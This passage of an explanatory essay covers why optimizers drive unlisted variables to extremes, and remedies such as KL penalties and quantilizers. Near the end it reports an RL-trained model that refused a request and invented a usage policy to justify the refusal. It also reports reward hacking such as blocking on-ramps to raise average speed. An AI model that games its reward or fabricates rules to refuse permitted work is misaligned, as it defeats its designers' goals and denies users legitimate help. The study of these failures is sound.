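When there are more nutritional requirements, the solution can include more foods. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) gives a diet of twelve foods for a woman aged 25 to 50 that costs $1.47 a day. It includes 0.00724 ounces of beef liver a day, or about a fifth of a gram. Such an impractical portion can appear because the nonzero amounts at a vertex are whatever makes the binding constraints hold exactly. According to Cottle and colleagues, the main users of this kind of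 calculation are makers of animal feed.

### Dantzig's vinegar

In the 1950s Dantzig, by then at the RAND Corporation, used the method to plan his own diet. His doctor had told him to lose weight, and he wanted to feel as full as possible on less than 1,500 calories a day. He measured how filling a food was by its weight minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer and told his wife Anne that he would eat whatever diet it produced.

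According to the passages quoted by Conversable Economist, the first menu was a bit odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so every gallon counted as solid food. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it. The calorie limit presumably kept the amount finite.

The next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. The model had no limit on salt. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements didn't include one, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig limited himself to three cubes.

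The third menu included two pounds of bran, because the model did not limit how much bran a person could eat. Anne doubted Dantzig would live to reach the hospital if he ate that much. When he added a limit on bran, the menu included two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead, apparently because the two had similar nutritional contents and the molasses had no limit. Anne then put him on a diet she had devised herself, using some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

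Some details of the story may have been embellished. *Optimized Diet*, a textbook extract, reports that the computer recommended "several liters" of vinegar and describes the story's truth as "not entirely out of the question". Dantzig also claimed that his limit on bouillon led to upper bounds on variables in linear programming, but Cottle and colleagues trace his method for handling such bounds to the scheduling of computer jobs at RAND, where each project had a weekly limit on hours. The story still shows how a linear model can go wrong, even if it isn't exact.

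Vinegar is a poor example of Russell's claim, because it was in the objective, with the wrong coefficient. Salt is a much better example, because it was in neither the objective nor the constraints, and allowing more of it allowed more bouillon, which counted as filling. In the terms used earlier, salt was an omitted, coupled variable, and V rose with it.

Linearity made this worse because the two-hundredth bouillon cube in Dantzig's model was as filling as the first, though a real person would have stopped wanting more long before then. A model in which each extra serving of a food was less filling might have spread the calories over more foods, even without a limit on bouillon.

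Upper bounds don't make a linear problem's solutions less likely to lie at limits either. With a bound on each food, a variable at a vertex can equal its upper limit as well as zero, and at most m variables lie strictly between their limits, where m counts only the constraints that link several variables. A plan with a thousand quantities and twenty shared constraints would have at least 980 quantities at their upper or lower limits. Dantzig's bound on bouillon would probably have left him with exactly three cubes a day, which he could have eaten but which is still a corner solution.

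### Corners in the middle of the range

The theorem places the solution at a vertex, but the individual variables need not all be at their own limits. The best setting of the oven dial is five, halfway along, because two constraints meet there to form a vertex. If jugs earn $4, the potter makes three bowls and one jug, although four bowls or two jugs would also have been possible.

In a linear problem, a mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible, and its score is the same mixture of their scores. The best-reachable value V(y) therefore can't dip in the middle the way it did for the cook with the refrigerator and the hot plate. With a finite number of constraints, V is made of straight pieces whose slope can only fall as y increases. If V has a single highest point, that point is either at a limit of y or at a kink between two pieces, where a different constraint becomes the bottleneck.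 An examiner who expects the omitted variable to stay away from its limits should then be able to name a bottleneck on each side of that point.

The count of nonzero variables is also less useful for totals than for quantities the optimizer sets directly. If Dantzig had added the total salt in his diet as a variable, he would also have needed an equation setting it equal to the salt in all the foods together. With one more constraint as well as one more variable, salt could have taken a value between its limits. Much of what people care about is a total of this kind, such as the pollution from all the factories in a region. To find out where a total ends up, an examiner has to go back to V.

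*Optimized Diet* contains an example in which no variable is at a limit. A restaurant has to add vitamins A and C and fiber to its dishes as cheaply as possible, using carrots, cabbage and a stockpile of pickled cucumbers. With three foods and three binding requirements, none of the foods has to be at zero. The cheapest addition to each dish is 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber. The model sets no upper limit on cucumber, so 290 grams isn't at a limit, but according to the textbook the dish probably wouldn't pass another inspection.

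## Choosing the coordinates in which a value counts as extreme

A diner would probably call the restaurant's 290 grams of pickled cucumber extreme, though it isn't at a limit. Whether a value counts as extreme depends on the quantities used to describe the situation and their scales. This choice is called the *parameterization*, and a problem usually allows many.

### One solution with two answers

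Suppose one pump adds water to a tank at rate a and another drains it at rate b, and each can move 0 to 10 liters a minute. The objective is to fill the tank as fast as possible, so we maximize a − b by running the inlet pump at full speed and leaving the drain pump off.

| Quantity | Range | Value at the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet pump, a | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| Drain pump, b | 0 to 10 | 0 |
| Net inflow, a − b | −10 to 10 | 10 |
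| Total pumped, a + b | 0 to 20 | 10 |

Three of these quantities are at a limit, and the total is in the exact middle of its range.

Whether the optimizer pushed its omitted variable to an extreme depends on which variables describe the tank. An engineer might use the net inflow and the drain pump's speed, b. The objective depends only on the net inflow, and the omitted b ends up at zero, as Russell's claim would suggest. Someone paying for the electricity might instead use the net inflow and the total pumped, which also determine both pump speeds. The objective still depends only on the net inflow, but the omitted variable is now the total pumped, which ends up halfway along its range.

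The best-reachable value V is consistent with what both people say. As a function of b, it is 10 − b, which is highest at b = 0. As a function of the total t, it is the smaller of t and 20 − t, which is highest at t = 10. So when Russell writes of the "remaining" variables, he hasn't yet said which ones he means, because an objective that depends on k of n variables doesn't determine how to describe everything else.

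If we can choose any quantity as a coordinate after seeing the solution, the claim can't fail. We can always find a quantity that is at its maximum there, such as closeness to the solution itself.

### What survives a change of description

Being a vertex survives any invertible *affine* map, which is one that multiplies the coordinates by fixed numbers, adds the results together and adds constants. Going from a and b to a − b and a + b is an example. An affine map T takes mixtures to mixtures:

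T(tp + (1 − t)q) = tT(p) + (1 − t)T(q)

Here p and q are points and t is a number between 0 and 1. If the map turned a vertex into a mixture of two other feasible points, undoing the map would make the original vertex a mixture too, but a vertex is never a mixture of two other feasible points.

Other maps can create vertices. In the first river problem, an even split of the water lies in the middle of a straight edge. On logarithmic axes, that edge curves outward, and every point on it, including the even split, becomes a vertex. A dry river can't be plotted on these axes because zero has no logarithm.

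Whether a solution lies on the boundary of the feasible set depends less on the choice of coordinates than whether a variable takes an extreme value. A boundary point stays on the boundary under any invertible map that is continuous in both directions, as long as the map also covers the points just outside the feasible set. Under such a map, a point surrounded by feasible points remains surrounded by them, so interior points stay interior. The same is true of the inverse map, so a boundary point can't become an interior one. But being on the boundary means only that some constraint binds. The tank's solution is on the boundary in both descriptions, including the one in which the total is in the middle of its range.

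A quantity at its minimum or maximum stays there under any rescaling that preserves order. The flow from a closed tap is at its minimum whether we measure it in liters, gallons or the square root of liters. To describe the same situation with a variable that isn't at its limit, we have to use a different quantity.

Distance from the average depends much more on the choice of coordinates. *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification*, a set of course notes, points out that distances between data points depend on whether salaries are in dollars or thousands of dollars. It recommends dividing each variable by its standard deviation, which measures how widely its values spread. This removes the effect of units, but taking the logarithm of a variable can still change how far a value is from the average, relative to the others.

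Suppose a stream carries 1, 10 or 100 units of water on equal numbers of days. Its average flow is 37 and its standard deviation is about 45. A flood of 1,000 units is 21.5 standard deviations above the average, while a trickle of 0.01 units is only 0.8 below it. Even a dry stream is within one standard deviation of the average. In logarithms, the flood is 2.4 standard deviations above the average and the trickle is 3.7 below. So the flood is the more extreme event when flow is measured in units of water, but the trickle is more extreme when it is measured in logarithms.

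### Near a limit in fifty dimensions

A system with many variables will almost always have at least one near a limit, even if nobody has optimized anything. Suppose 50 independent variables are each equally likely to take any value in their range, and a value counts as near a limit if it is in the lowest or highest 5%. Each variable has a 90% chance of avoiding both ends. The chance that all 50 do is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the chance that at least one is near a limit is about 99.5%. The same share of a 50-dimensional cube's volume lies within 5% of its side length from a face.

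The course notes similarly show that in ten dimensions, a smaller cube needs edges 63% as long as the whole cube's to hold just 1% of its volume. They add that real data rarely fill a cube evenly, though many points will still be extreme in at least one variable. If all 50 variables rose and fell together instead of varying independently, the chance of finding one near a limit would drop back to 10%.

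An examiner can get better evidence by counting the variables near a limit. A random point in the cube has five on average, and the chance of eleven or more is under 1%. Variables exactly at a limit are stronger evidence than variables near one, because a random point has zero probability of landing exactly on a face. At a vertex of a linear problem with 50 bounded variables and five shared constraints, at least 45 variables are exactly at a limit. That would be hard to attribute to chance, but idle equipment can produce the same pattern because switched-off machines are at exactly zero.

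### Choosing the quantities in advance

The simplest fix is to name the quantities people care about before running the optimizer, then check whether each one ends up at a limit. The result doesn't depend on the parameterization, because the river's flow is the same whether the dam's software stores it directly or calculates it from other numbers. A condition on true utility, the measure of what the people concerned care about, doesn't depend on the parameterization either.

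This presupposes that someone can name the quantities, but testing the claim takes only one. Designers may be able to name a quantity and still have left it out of the objective, because people often know that they care about something long before they know how much weight to give it.

The test also assumes a range, and the limits of that range can be arbitrary. By this test, Dantzig's three bouillon cubes are extreme and the restaurant's pickled cucumber isn't, though most diners would judge them the other way around.

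### Rarity among ordinary states

Another way to repair the definition is to call a value extreme if it is rare in a reference distribution, which records how often ordinary states occur. This is closer to the diner's judgment, because few dishes contain 290 grams of pickled cucumber.

Rarity is difficult to measure because the usual measure for a continuous quantity, *probability density* (the probability per unit of the scale), changes with the scale. Suppose the sides of square garden plots are equally likely to be any length up to ten meters. No size is rarer than any other when measured by side length, but the largest plots look 20 times as rare as the smallest when measured by area, because 10% of plots are under one square meter and only 0.5% are between 99 and 100 square meters.

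Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that if every state has a positive density, then for practically any scores assigned to the states, some continuous, invertible change of coordinates gives each state a density equal to its score. A critic could therefore choose coordinates that make the most ordinary states look the rarest. Requiring a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't solve this problem, because in two or more dimensions another change of coordinates can swap the densities of two states without changing the overall distribution.

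Two measures stay the same when the coordinates change. One is the ratio of two probability densities, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. But this requires a second distribution for comparison. The other is the probability of a whole region of states, which requires someone to choose the regions. For a single quantity, a natural choice is the lowest and highest 1% of ordinary values. For example, the driest 1% of days are the same days whether the amount of water is measured directly or on a logarithmic scale.

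Checking only the tails can miss unusual values. A door is usually open or shut, so one that stays half open all day is unusual, but it is in neither tail. Checking many quantities also causes false alarms. With 50 independent quantities, about 64% of ordinary days would fall in the top or bottom 1% for at least one of them. Keeping false alarms to about one day in a hundred would mean using the top and bottom 0.01%, and estimating such a small tail takes far more than 10,000 days of records.

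Calling a value extreme also requires deciding what is ordinary. Five units of water may be rare in a river's records since the dam was built but ordinary in the records from before. Someone has to judge which period to use as the standard, and changing the mathematics doesn't remove the need for that judgment.

### Leaving the range where the proxy worked

The remaining repair comes from work on Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its connection with the goal. In the *extremal* variant, selecting for the proxy leads to states where the old relationship no longer holds. On this view, a state is extreme if it lies outside the range where the proxy was known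 to track the goal.

A model that works over the usual range can fail at extreme values because it was too simple all along, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. It can also fail because the relationship itself changes, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can handle and its readings come out too low.

Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which introduced the four variants, gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Height helps in basketball, but Wadlow's came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

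The post also gives a mathematical example. Suppose a proxy and a goal are correlated and both average zero, but every possible state lies inside a circle centered on that average. Among a handful of states, the one with the highest proxy will tend to have a good value of the goal. If we choose from an enormous number instead, we get a state close to the point on the circle's edge where the proxy is highest. The goal is zero at that point because of the shape of the feasible set, despite the correlation.

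The goal in this example ends up in the exact middle of its range. Adopting the Goodhart definition therefore replaces the question of where an omitted variable goes with the question of whether the objective still measures what it should. The new question may well be more important, but Russell's mathematical claim doesn't address it.

The choice of coordinates doesn't affect whether a proxy tracked its goal in the observed states, but it can affect whether a new state counts as within the observed range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the extremal variant to the difference between *interpolation*, predicting between observed points, and *extrapolation*, predicting beyond them. One common definition counts a new point as interpolation if it is a mixture of observed points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found that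 new points in ordinary data almost never meet this definition once there are enough dimensions, so nearly all of them would count as extreme. They described 50,000 photographs by features from an image-recognition network. With ten features, 92% of new photographs were mixtures of the old ones, but with 30, none were.

A better approach is to ask how much more often the optimizer visits each state than ordinary behavior does. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of acting such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the goal have a correlation r. In its traffic simulation, the goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed tends to mean shorter commutes. A program trained to maximize average speed used the cars it controlled to block highway on-ramps. Traffic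 on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely, a state that human drivers almost never cause.

Their measure, the chi-squared divergence χ², takes the ratio of the new frequency of each state to the old one, averages it over the states the optimizer visits, and subtracts one. Because it uses ratios, it survives a change of coordinates. If the optimizer raises the proxy by g standard deviations, their theorem implies that the goal must also improve whenever

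χ² < g²/(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.8 and a gain of three standard deviations, the goal is safe up to a divergence of 25 but may be harmed beyond that.

This requires measuring the goal well enough to know r, at least in ordinary conditions. The correlation also depends on the scale of the goal, so replacing commute times with their logarithms would change the answer. The guarantee covers only states that the base policy sometimes visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) note in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the correlation does not restrict the goal's value in states the base policy never visits, so that value can be arbitrarily bad.

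*AGI is likely to be cautious* prefers to ask whether a state can be reversed rather than whether it is extreme. Reversibility doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. But the paper concedes that the universe as a whole may never return exactly to an earlier state, so someone still has to choose which features must be restored.

### A version that could be false

The claim is testable only if, before seeing the result, we specify a quantity, an objective that omits it, and a standard for calling its values extreme. For the courier company, the claim might be, "When the software plans routes to deliver as many parcels as possible, couriers will get less rest than they did on 99% of days last year." If they get as much rest as usual, the claim is false for this software.

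A version based on limits would be "The software will schedule no rest at all." If couriers usually rest for 40 minutes and the software gives them 15, this version is false, but the earlier version may be true. If the company never gave them any rest, this version can be true but the earlier one can't.

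## Using curvature, penalties and regularization to keep variables away from limits

If the courier company's software schedules no rest, the company can change the objective to make each extra parcel count for less than the one before, penalize unusual schedules, or stop counting parcels past a target. These changes affect an omitted variable such as rest in very different ways.

### Diminishing returns

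The music student who maximized a² + b² spent all ten hours on one instrument because each hour on it added more than the one before. If the objective is √a + √b instead, each hour on an instrument adds less than the one before, so the student does better by splitting the time. Five hours on each instrument gives about 4.5, compared with about 3.2 for ten hours on one.

This objective is *concave*, meaning that a mixture of two choices scores at least as much as the average of their scores, weighted in the same proportions. The best split can be uneven. If the violin counts double, making the objective 2√a + √b, the best split is eight hours of violin and two of piano.

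We can find this split by comparing what a little more time on each instrument would add. If violin practice would add more points per hour, the student should move time from the piano to the violin. This lowers the violin's rate and raises the piano's, and the student should stop when the two are equal. At eight and two hours, both are about 0.35 points an hour. If the variables have different prices, the gains per dollar have to match instead. Economists call this the *tangency condition* because, on a graph, the curve of equally good choices touches the budget line at that point without crossing it.

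A concave objective can still have its best point at a limit. Suppose the piano adds a steady 0.1 points an hour, so that the objective is √a + 0.1b. Even the tenth hour of violin adds about 0.16 points, so the student never plays the piano.

Economists often rule this out with the *Inada conditions*, which Ken-Ichi Inada introduced in 1963. They require a concave function that starts at zero to have a slope that becomes infinite as the quantity approaches zero and approaches zero as the quantity grows without limit. The square root meets these conditions. Its slope is 5 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.0001, so an instrument with almost no practice time always gains more from an extra minute than the other one loses. In models of economic growth, the conditions rule out economies that end up with no capital or accumulate it forever.

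The Inada conditions don't keep a variable away from an upper limit. If the violin teacher has only three hours free, the student who maximizes √a + √b will use all three.

### Why concavity doesn't protect omitted variables

Now suppose the ten hours must also cover exercise, y, which the objective omits. We maximize √x₁ + √x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ + y ≤ 10, where x₁ and x₂ are the hours on each instrument. The best choice is x₁ = x₂ = 5 and y = 0. For a fixed y, the highest value the objective can reach is V(y) = √(20 − 2y), which falls steadily as y grows from 0 to 10.

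Diminishing returns keep the violin from taking all the piano's practice time because both instruments are in the objective. Exercise is not, so diminishing returns only weaken the incentive to cut it. With ten hours available, an extra hour of practice adds about 0.22 points, and with a thousand it adds about 0.02. An exact maximizer will still give up an hour of exercise for 0.02 points. The incentive disappears only if extra practice stops helping altogether, as extra water did for the crops.

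Even adding exercise to the objective may not help much. If the added term is 0.01√y, with a hundredth of an instrument's weight, its slope is infinite at zero, so the best plan includes some exercise, but less than two seconds of it.

Curvature in the constraints can keep an omitted variable away from its limits. In the waterwheel example, half the water stays in the river because it helps supply the fields.

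### Penalties for leaving a default

A more direct approach is to charge the optimizer for moving y away from a default value. Suppose the dam operator wants as much water as possible for the fields, x + y can't exceed 10, and the river normally gets y₀ units. The new objective is

x − (k/2)(y − y₀)²

where k is the strength of the penalty. Taking a little more water from the river gains one point per unit for the fields and costs k(y₀ − y) points per unit in penalty. These balance when

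y = y₀ − 1/k

as long as the result isn't negative. With a default of four units, k = 1 leaves the river three units and k = 0.25 leaves it dry. Even k = 10 leaves it only 3.9, because the penalty is flat at the default and the first small departure is almost free.

The 1 in this formula is the shadow price of water. If water became three times as valuable to the farmer, the river would lose 3/k units. With k = 1, it would keep one unit instead of three. A penalty that works under ordinary conditions may therefore be too weak once the optimizer finds a more profitable use for y.

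An absolute-value penalty, k|y − y₀|, grows by k with every unit taken. If k is above 1, the operator leaves the river at exactly four units. If k is below 1, the operator takes everything, and at k = 1 any amount from zero to four is equally good. We can rewrite this problem as a linear one, which is why the solution jumps as the potter's plan did.

The shape of the penalty also matters when there are several omitted variables. Suppose the operator has to take a total of ten units from ten streams. The squared penalty is 5k if the operator takes one unit from each stream and 50k if all ten come from one stream. The absolute-value penalty is 10k either way, so it does not discourage the operator from draining one stream.

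A penalty can make things worse if it pulls a variable toward a badly chosen default. Many statistical methods penalize variables for being far from zero. If the variable is a river's flow, zero means a dry river, so such a penalty would push the solution toward draining it.

Preparing for errors in the data can have the same effect as adding a penalty, even if nobody chose a default. But all the penalties above contain y, so someone had to think of y. This is a problem for *impact penalties*, which penalize an optimizer for changing the world in general, in the hope of protecting things nobody listed. They need a measure of change, and if that measure covers rivers and air but not noise, the optimizer can make as much noise as helps its objective. A measure that covers everything still has to weigh one change against another, and a tiny weight on noise is as ineffective as a tiny k. The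 penalty can limit noise indirectly, for example by penalizing engine speed, but only if quiet engines are also slow.

### Staying close to a base distribution

Another kind of penalty covers every variable in the description of a state, without anyone choosing a default for each. It starts from a *base distribution* P(x, y), which records how often each combination of x and y occurs before optimization, and charges for changing those frequencies. The usual charge for moving to a new distribution D is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

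KL(D‖P) = the average of log(D/P) over the states that D visits

It is zero when D equals P and positive otherwise. It depends only on ratios of probabilities, so, like the chi-squared divergence, it stays the same when the coordinates change.

The optimizer chooses D to maximize

λ × (average reward under D) − KL(D‖P)

where λ is the strength of the optimization relative to the penalty. The best choice is the base distribution reweighted by the reward r:

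T(x, y) = P(x, y) × exp(λr) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the score of any D, in the notation used here, equals log Z − KL(D‖T). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when D and T match, so T is the unique best choice.

Now suppose the reward depends only on x. We can write P(x, y) as P(x) × P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the frequency of y among states with that value of x. States with the same x have the same reward, so the reweighting multiplies them all by the same number:

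T(x, y) = [P(x) × exp(λr(x)) / Z] × P(y|x)

Among states with a given x, the omitted variable y has exactly the same distribution as before. Its overall distribution changes only because the optimizer visits some values of x more often, and y tends to be different at those values.

For example, suppose x and y are normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have correlation ρ. If the reward is x, the average of x shifts by λ and the average of y by ρλ. With λ = 3 and ρ = 0.2, the average of x rises by 3 standard deviations and that of y by 0.6. If ρ is zero, the average of y doesn't move, however large λ is.

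With the penalty, a weak correlation between x and y produces only a small shift in y, but a strong correlation still produces a large one. For example, if a student spends every hour either studying or sleeping, the correlation is −1, and each extra hour of study takes away an hour of sleep.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an outcome with zero probability in the base distribution stays at zero. But a rare outcome can become common. Suppose one state has a one-in-a-million chance and a reward 10 points higher than every other state's. With λ = 2, the reweighting multiplies its odds by e²⁰, about 485 million, so the state becomes almost certain.

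According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the penalty limits how much behavior changes but not the direction of the change. For the penalty to guarantee that a bad outcome stays rare, the outcome must have been rare to begin with and the divergence must be small. Still, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under a mild condition some proxy objective and some λ will improve on the base. It also treats early stopping as another way to restrain an optimizer.

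### Whether language models still train with this penalty

Developers use the KL penalty when they train language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The base distribution comes from a *reference model*, usually a copy of the model from before this training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty is meant to prevent the model's language from drifting, and to stop the model from over-optimizing the reward or forgetting what it could do before.

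Whether developers still include the penalty depends largely on where the reward comes from. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they typically include it when the reward comes from another neural network trained on human preferences, because the model may otherwise exploit that network's errors.

Many developers now leave the penalty out when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from which several later systems borrow, has no such term in its objective. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed it "as a common practice", and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes recent large open systems as having converged on omitting it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left it out because the second model it requires wouldn't fit in the memory of two graphics processors. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths,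 and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

Results without the penalty are mixed. The Olmo 3 team saw neither over-optimization nor instability, and *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found no noticeable difference between training runs with and without it. But in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch with sparse rewards and no penalty made more errors as training went on. The penalty in that experiment tied each model to a recent version of itself, so the result is weak evidence about penalties that use a fixed reference model.

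Keeping a weak penalty doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), the reward in a run with a penalty weight of 0.001 still crashed to zero after about 900 steps. The paper attributes this to the penalty restraining the average departure from the reference model but not the individual updates that destabilize training. A stronger penalty might have helped, but in the coding experiments of *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), a stronger penalty sharply limited how much the model improved, though it preserved most of the range of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts.

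The most worrying results come from tasks where a program can't check the answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from other language models acting as judges. They left the penalty off by default because they hadn't seen it improve performance. One small model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. On a creative writing test, a different judge preferred its answers to those of a much stronger model about 90% of the time. Answers like these were presumably very rare before training, so they would count as extreme by the rarity standard.

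Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. In the example with normal variables, each replacement allows another shift of λ in x and ρλ in y, so ten rounds allow ten times the shift. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that replacing the reference model worked better than weakening the penalty.

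Theory suggests that even a tiny penalty can matter. If every answer is either right or wrong, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that as the penalty shrinks toward zero, the best distribution approaches the base distribution restricted to right answers. Omitted qualities such as tone would then vary as much among right answers as they did before. Without a penalty, the objective no longer refers to the base distribution, and in the model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training collapses onto whichever successful strategies were most likely at the start.

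In practice, training may not optimize toward the distribution T even when the code includes the penalty. There are too many possible texts to compute the divergence exactly, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues show that one way of adding the estimate has no effect on average, and that the version in GRPO, a popular training algorithm, doesn't optimize the intended objective. An examiner who finds a KL penalty in a system's code therefore has to check how the program applies it.

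### Capped objectives and quantilizers

A designer can also remove the reason to move y. Suppose the dam operator's objective is the smaller of x and 6. The operator is then indifferent to the spare water, as when the crops needed only six units, so the river could still end up with nothing. But if the default is four units, adding a penalty with any k above zero leaves the river with exactly four, because the operator gains nothing by moving y away from the default.

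A cap works only if the optimizer can reach it without using everything available. With a cap of 12, the operator still takes all ten units. If the outcome is uncertain, the optimizer can keep improving its chances of reaching the cap, like the AI that has to make 15 widgets.

A *quantilizer* also stops short of the maximum, but it chooses among the good options according to how common they are. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, whose *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected score, keeps the top share q, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) notes that q = 1 imitates the base,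 while a q close to zero selects the best action that the base ever includes.

A quantilizer keeps actions whose total probability under the base distribution was q and scales their probabilities up to total 1. No action or outcome can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the base distribution has a 0.001 chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 0.1 chance. This holds even if nobody thought of the disaster when writing the objective. But if the base risk is 0.01 or more, the bound is at least 1 and doesn't limit the risk.

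The KL penalty has no such limit on individual outcomes. The one-in-a-million state could become almost certain under that penalty, but its probability could rise to at most one in ten thousand under this quantilizer. The two methods behave similarly for ordinary variation. In the example with normal variables, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises the average of x by about 2.7 and the average of y by about 2.7ρ.

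MIRI also considers the objection that an optimizer seeking only a good enough result may build a maximizer, because that may be an effective way to get one. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. However, Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a quantilizer chooses separately at each step, the increases in probability multiply. With q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions could become up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

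Taylor's performance guarantee also requires a limit on how much good the omitted factors can do. Otherwise, as Carey shows, a quantilizer can do arbitrarily badly even if the base does well on average. The base might include terrible actions that a few wonderful ones make up for, and the quantilizer might keep only the terrible ones.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using human play as the base and a flawed score as the objective. In one game, a one-legged robot was supposed to stay up and travel forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. A program that maximized the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than the maximizers in all three games. Compared with programs that imitated the human players, they did substantially better in the leaning game, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two.

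## Finding out how ties between equally good solutions are broken

A dam operator with a capped objective gains nothing from the spare water, but the river still ends up with a particular amount of it. When V is flat, that amount depends on the algorithm and often on its starting point.

Suppose we maximize x, where x and y can each take any value from 0 to 1. Every point with x = 1 is optimal, so the tied solutions form one side of a square. Three standard methods return different points on that side.

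| Method | Answer | What determines y |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex, starting at (0, 0) | (1, 0) | The starting corner |
| Simplex, starting at (0, 1) | (1, 1) | The starting corner |
| Log-barrier interior-point method | (1, 0.5) | The way the limits are written |
| Projected gradient ascent from (0.2, 0.3) | (1, 0.3) | The starting point |

### Corners, centers and starting points

Dantzig's simplex method moves only between vertices. At (0, 0), raising x improves the objective by one point per unit, while raising y adds nothing. The method therefore raises x to its limit, reaches (1, 0) and stops, because moving to (1, 1) wouldn't improve the objective. It can't return (1, 0.5) because that point isn't a vertex.

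An *interior-point method* travels through the inside of the feasible set. The log-barrier version adds a term for each limit that falls toward minus infinity as the point approaches that limit. Here it maximizes

x + r[ln x + ln(1 − x) + ln y + ln(1 − y)]

and repeats this with smaller and smaller values of r. The best x is about 0.91 when r = 0.1 and 0.99 when r = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as r approaches zero. Only the last two terms contain y, and their sum is highest at y = 0.5 for every r, so y stays there throughout.

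The point (1, 0.5) is the *analytic center* of the tied set. In a linear problem, this is the tied solution that maximizes the product of the distances to the constraints' limits, ignoring constraints that bind at every tied solution. Here that product is y(1 − y). McCormick and Witzgall (1997) point out in *Limits of SUMT Trajectories in Convex Programming* that a redundant constraint can move the center even though it excludes no solutions. If a programmer enters the limit y ≤ 1 nine times by mistake, the method maximizes y(1 − y)⁹ and returns y = 0.1.

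In nonlinear problems, the method may not converge to the center of the set of tied solutions. In one of McCormick and Witzgall's examples, the center is at 1 but the method converges to 1.2, because a redundant constraint left out of the definition of the center still contributes to the barrier.

*Gradient ascent* repeatedly steps in the direction in which the objective rises fastest. If a step leaves the feasible set, the projected version moves the point back to the nearest feasible point. With steps of 0.5, it goes from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.3) and then to (1.2, 0.3), which it moves back to (1, 0.3). The objective does not change with y, so y keeps its starting value.

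### Crossover

A commercial solver may use an interior-point method and still return a corner, because it then runs a step called *crossover*. Gurobi's manual page *Crossover* describes three phases. The solver first pushes variables to their bounds, then does the same for the multipliers, and finally uses the simplex method to repair anything the first two phases broke. In our example, the first phase would move y from 0.5 to 0 or 1. This doesn't change the objective, so an omitted variable can go to an extreme after the main optimization has finished.

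People use crossover to get a solution at a vertex. Touretzky, Luce and colleagues, writing for Gurobi, explain that solvers start from vertices when some variables have to be whole numbers. Crossover also supplies information about how the solution would respond to changes in the data. Anyone who needs neither can switch it off, and LINDO's *Barrier Crossover* suggests doing so to save time.

Whether crossover runs by default can depend on the algorithm. FICO's solver doesn't run it by default after the hybrid gradient algorithm, a newer method that suits graphics processors. This family of methods often gives inaccurate solutions. Crossover can correct them, but it is slow on large problems because most of its steps have to run one after another. Rothberg (2025), in *Backing PDHG into a Corner*, examines whether the gradient method can push its answer toward a corner of the tied set, to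 give crossover a better start. *Concurrent Crossover for PDHG* (2025) describes running several crossovers at once from different intermediate answers. If a program keeps whichever finishes first, the timing of the processors could determine whether y ends up at 0 or 1.

### Implicit bias

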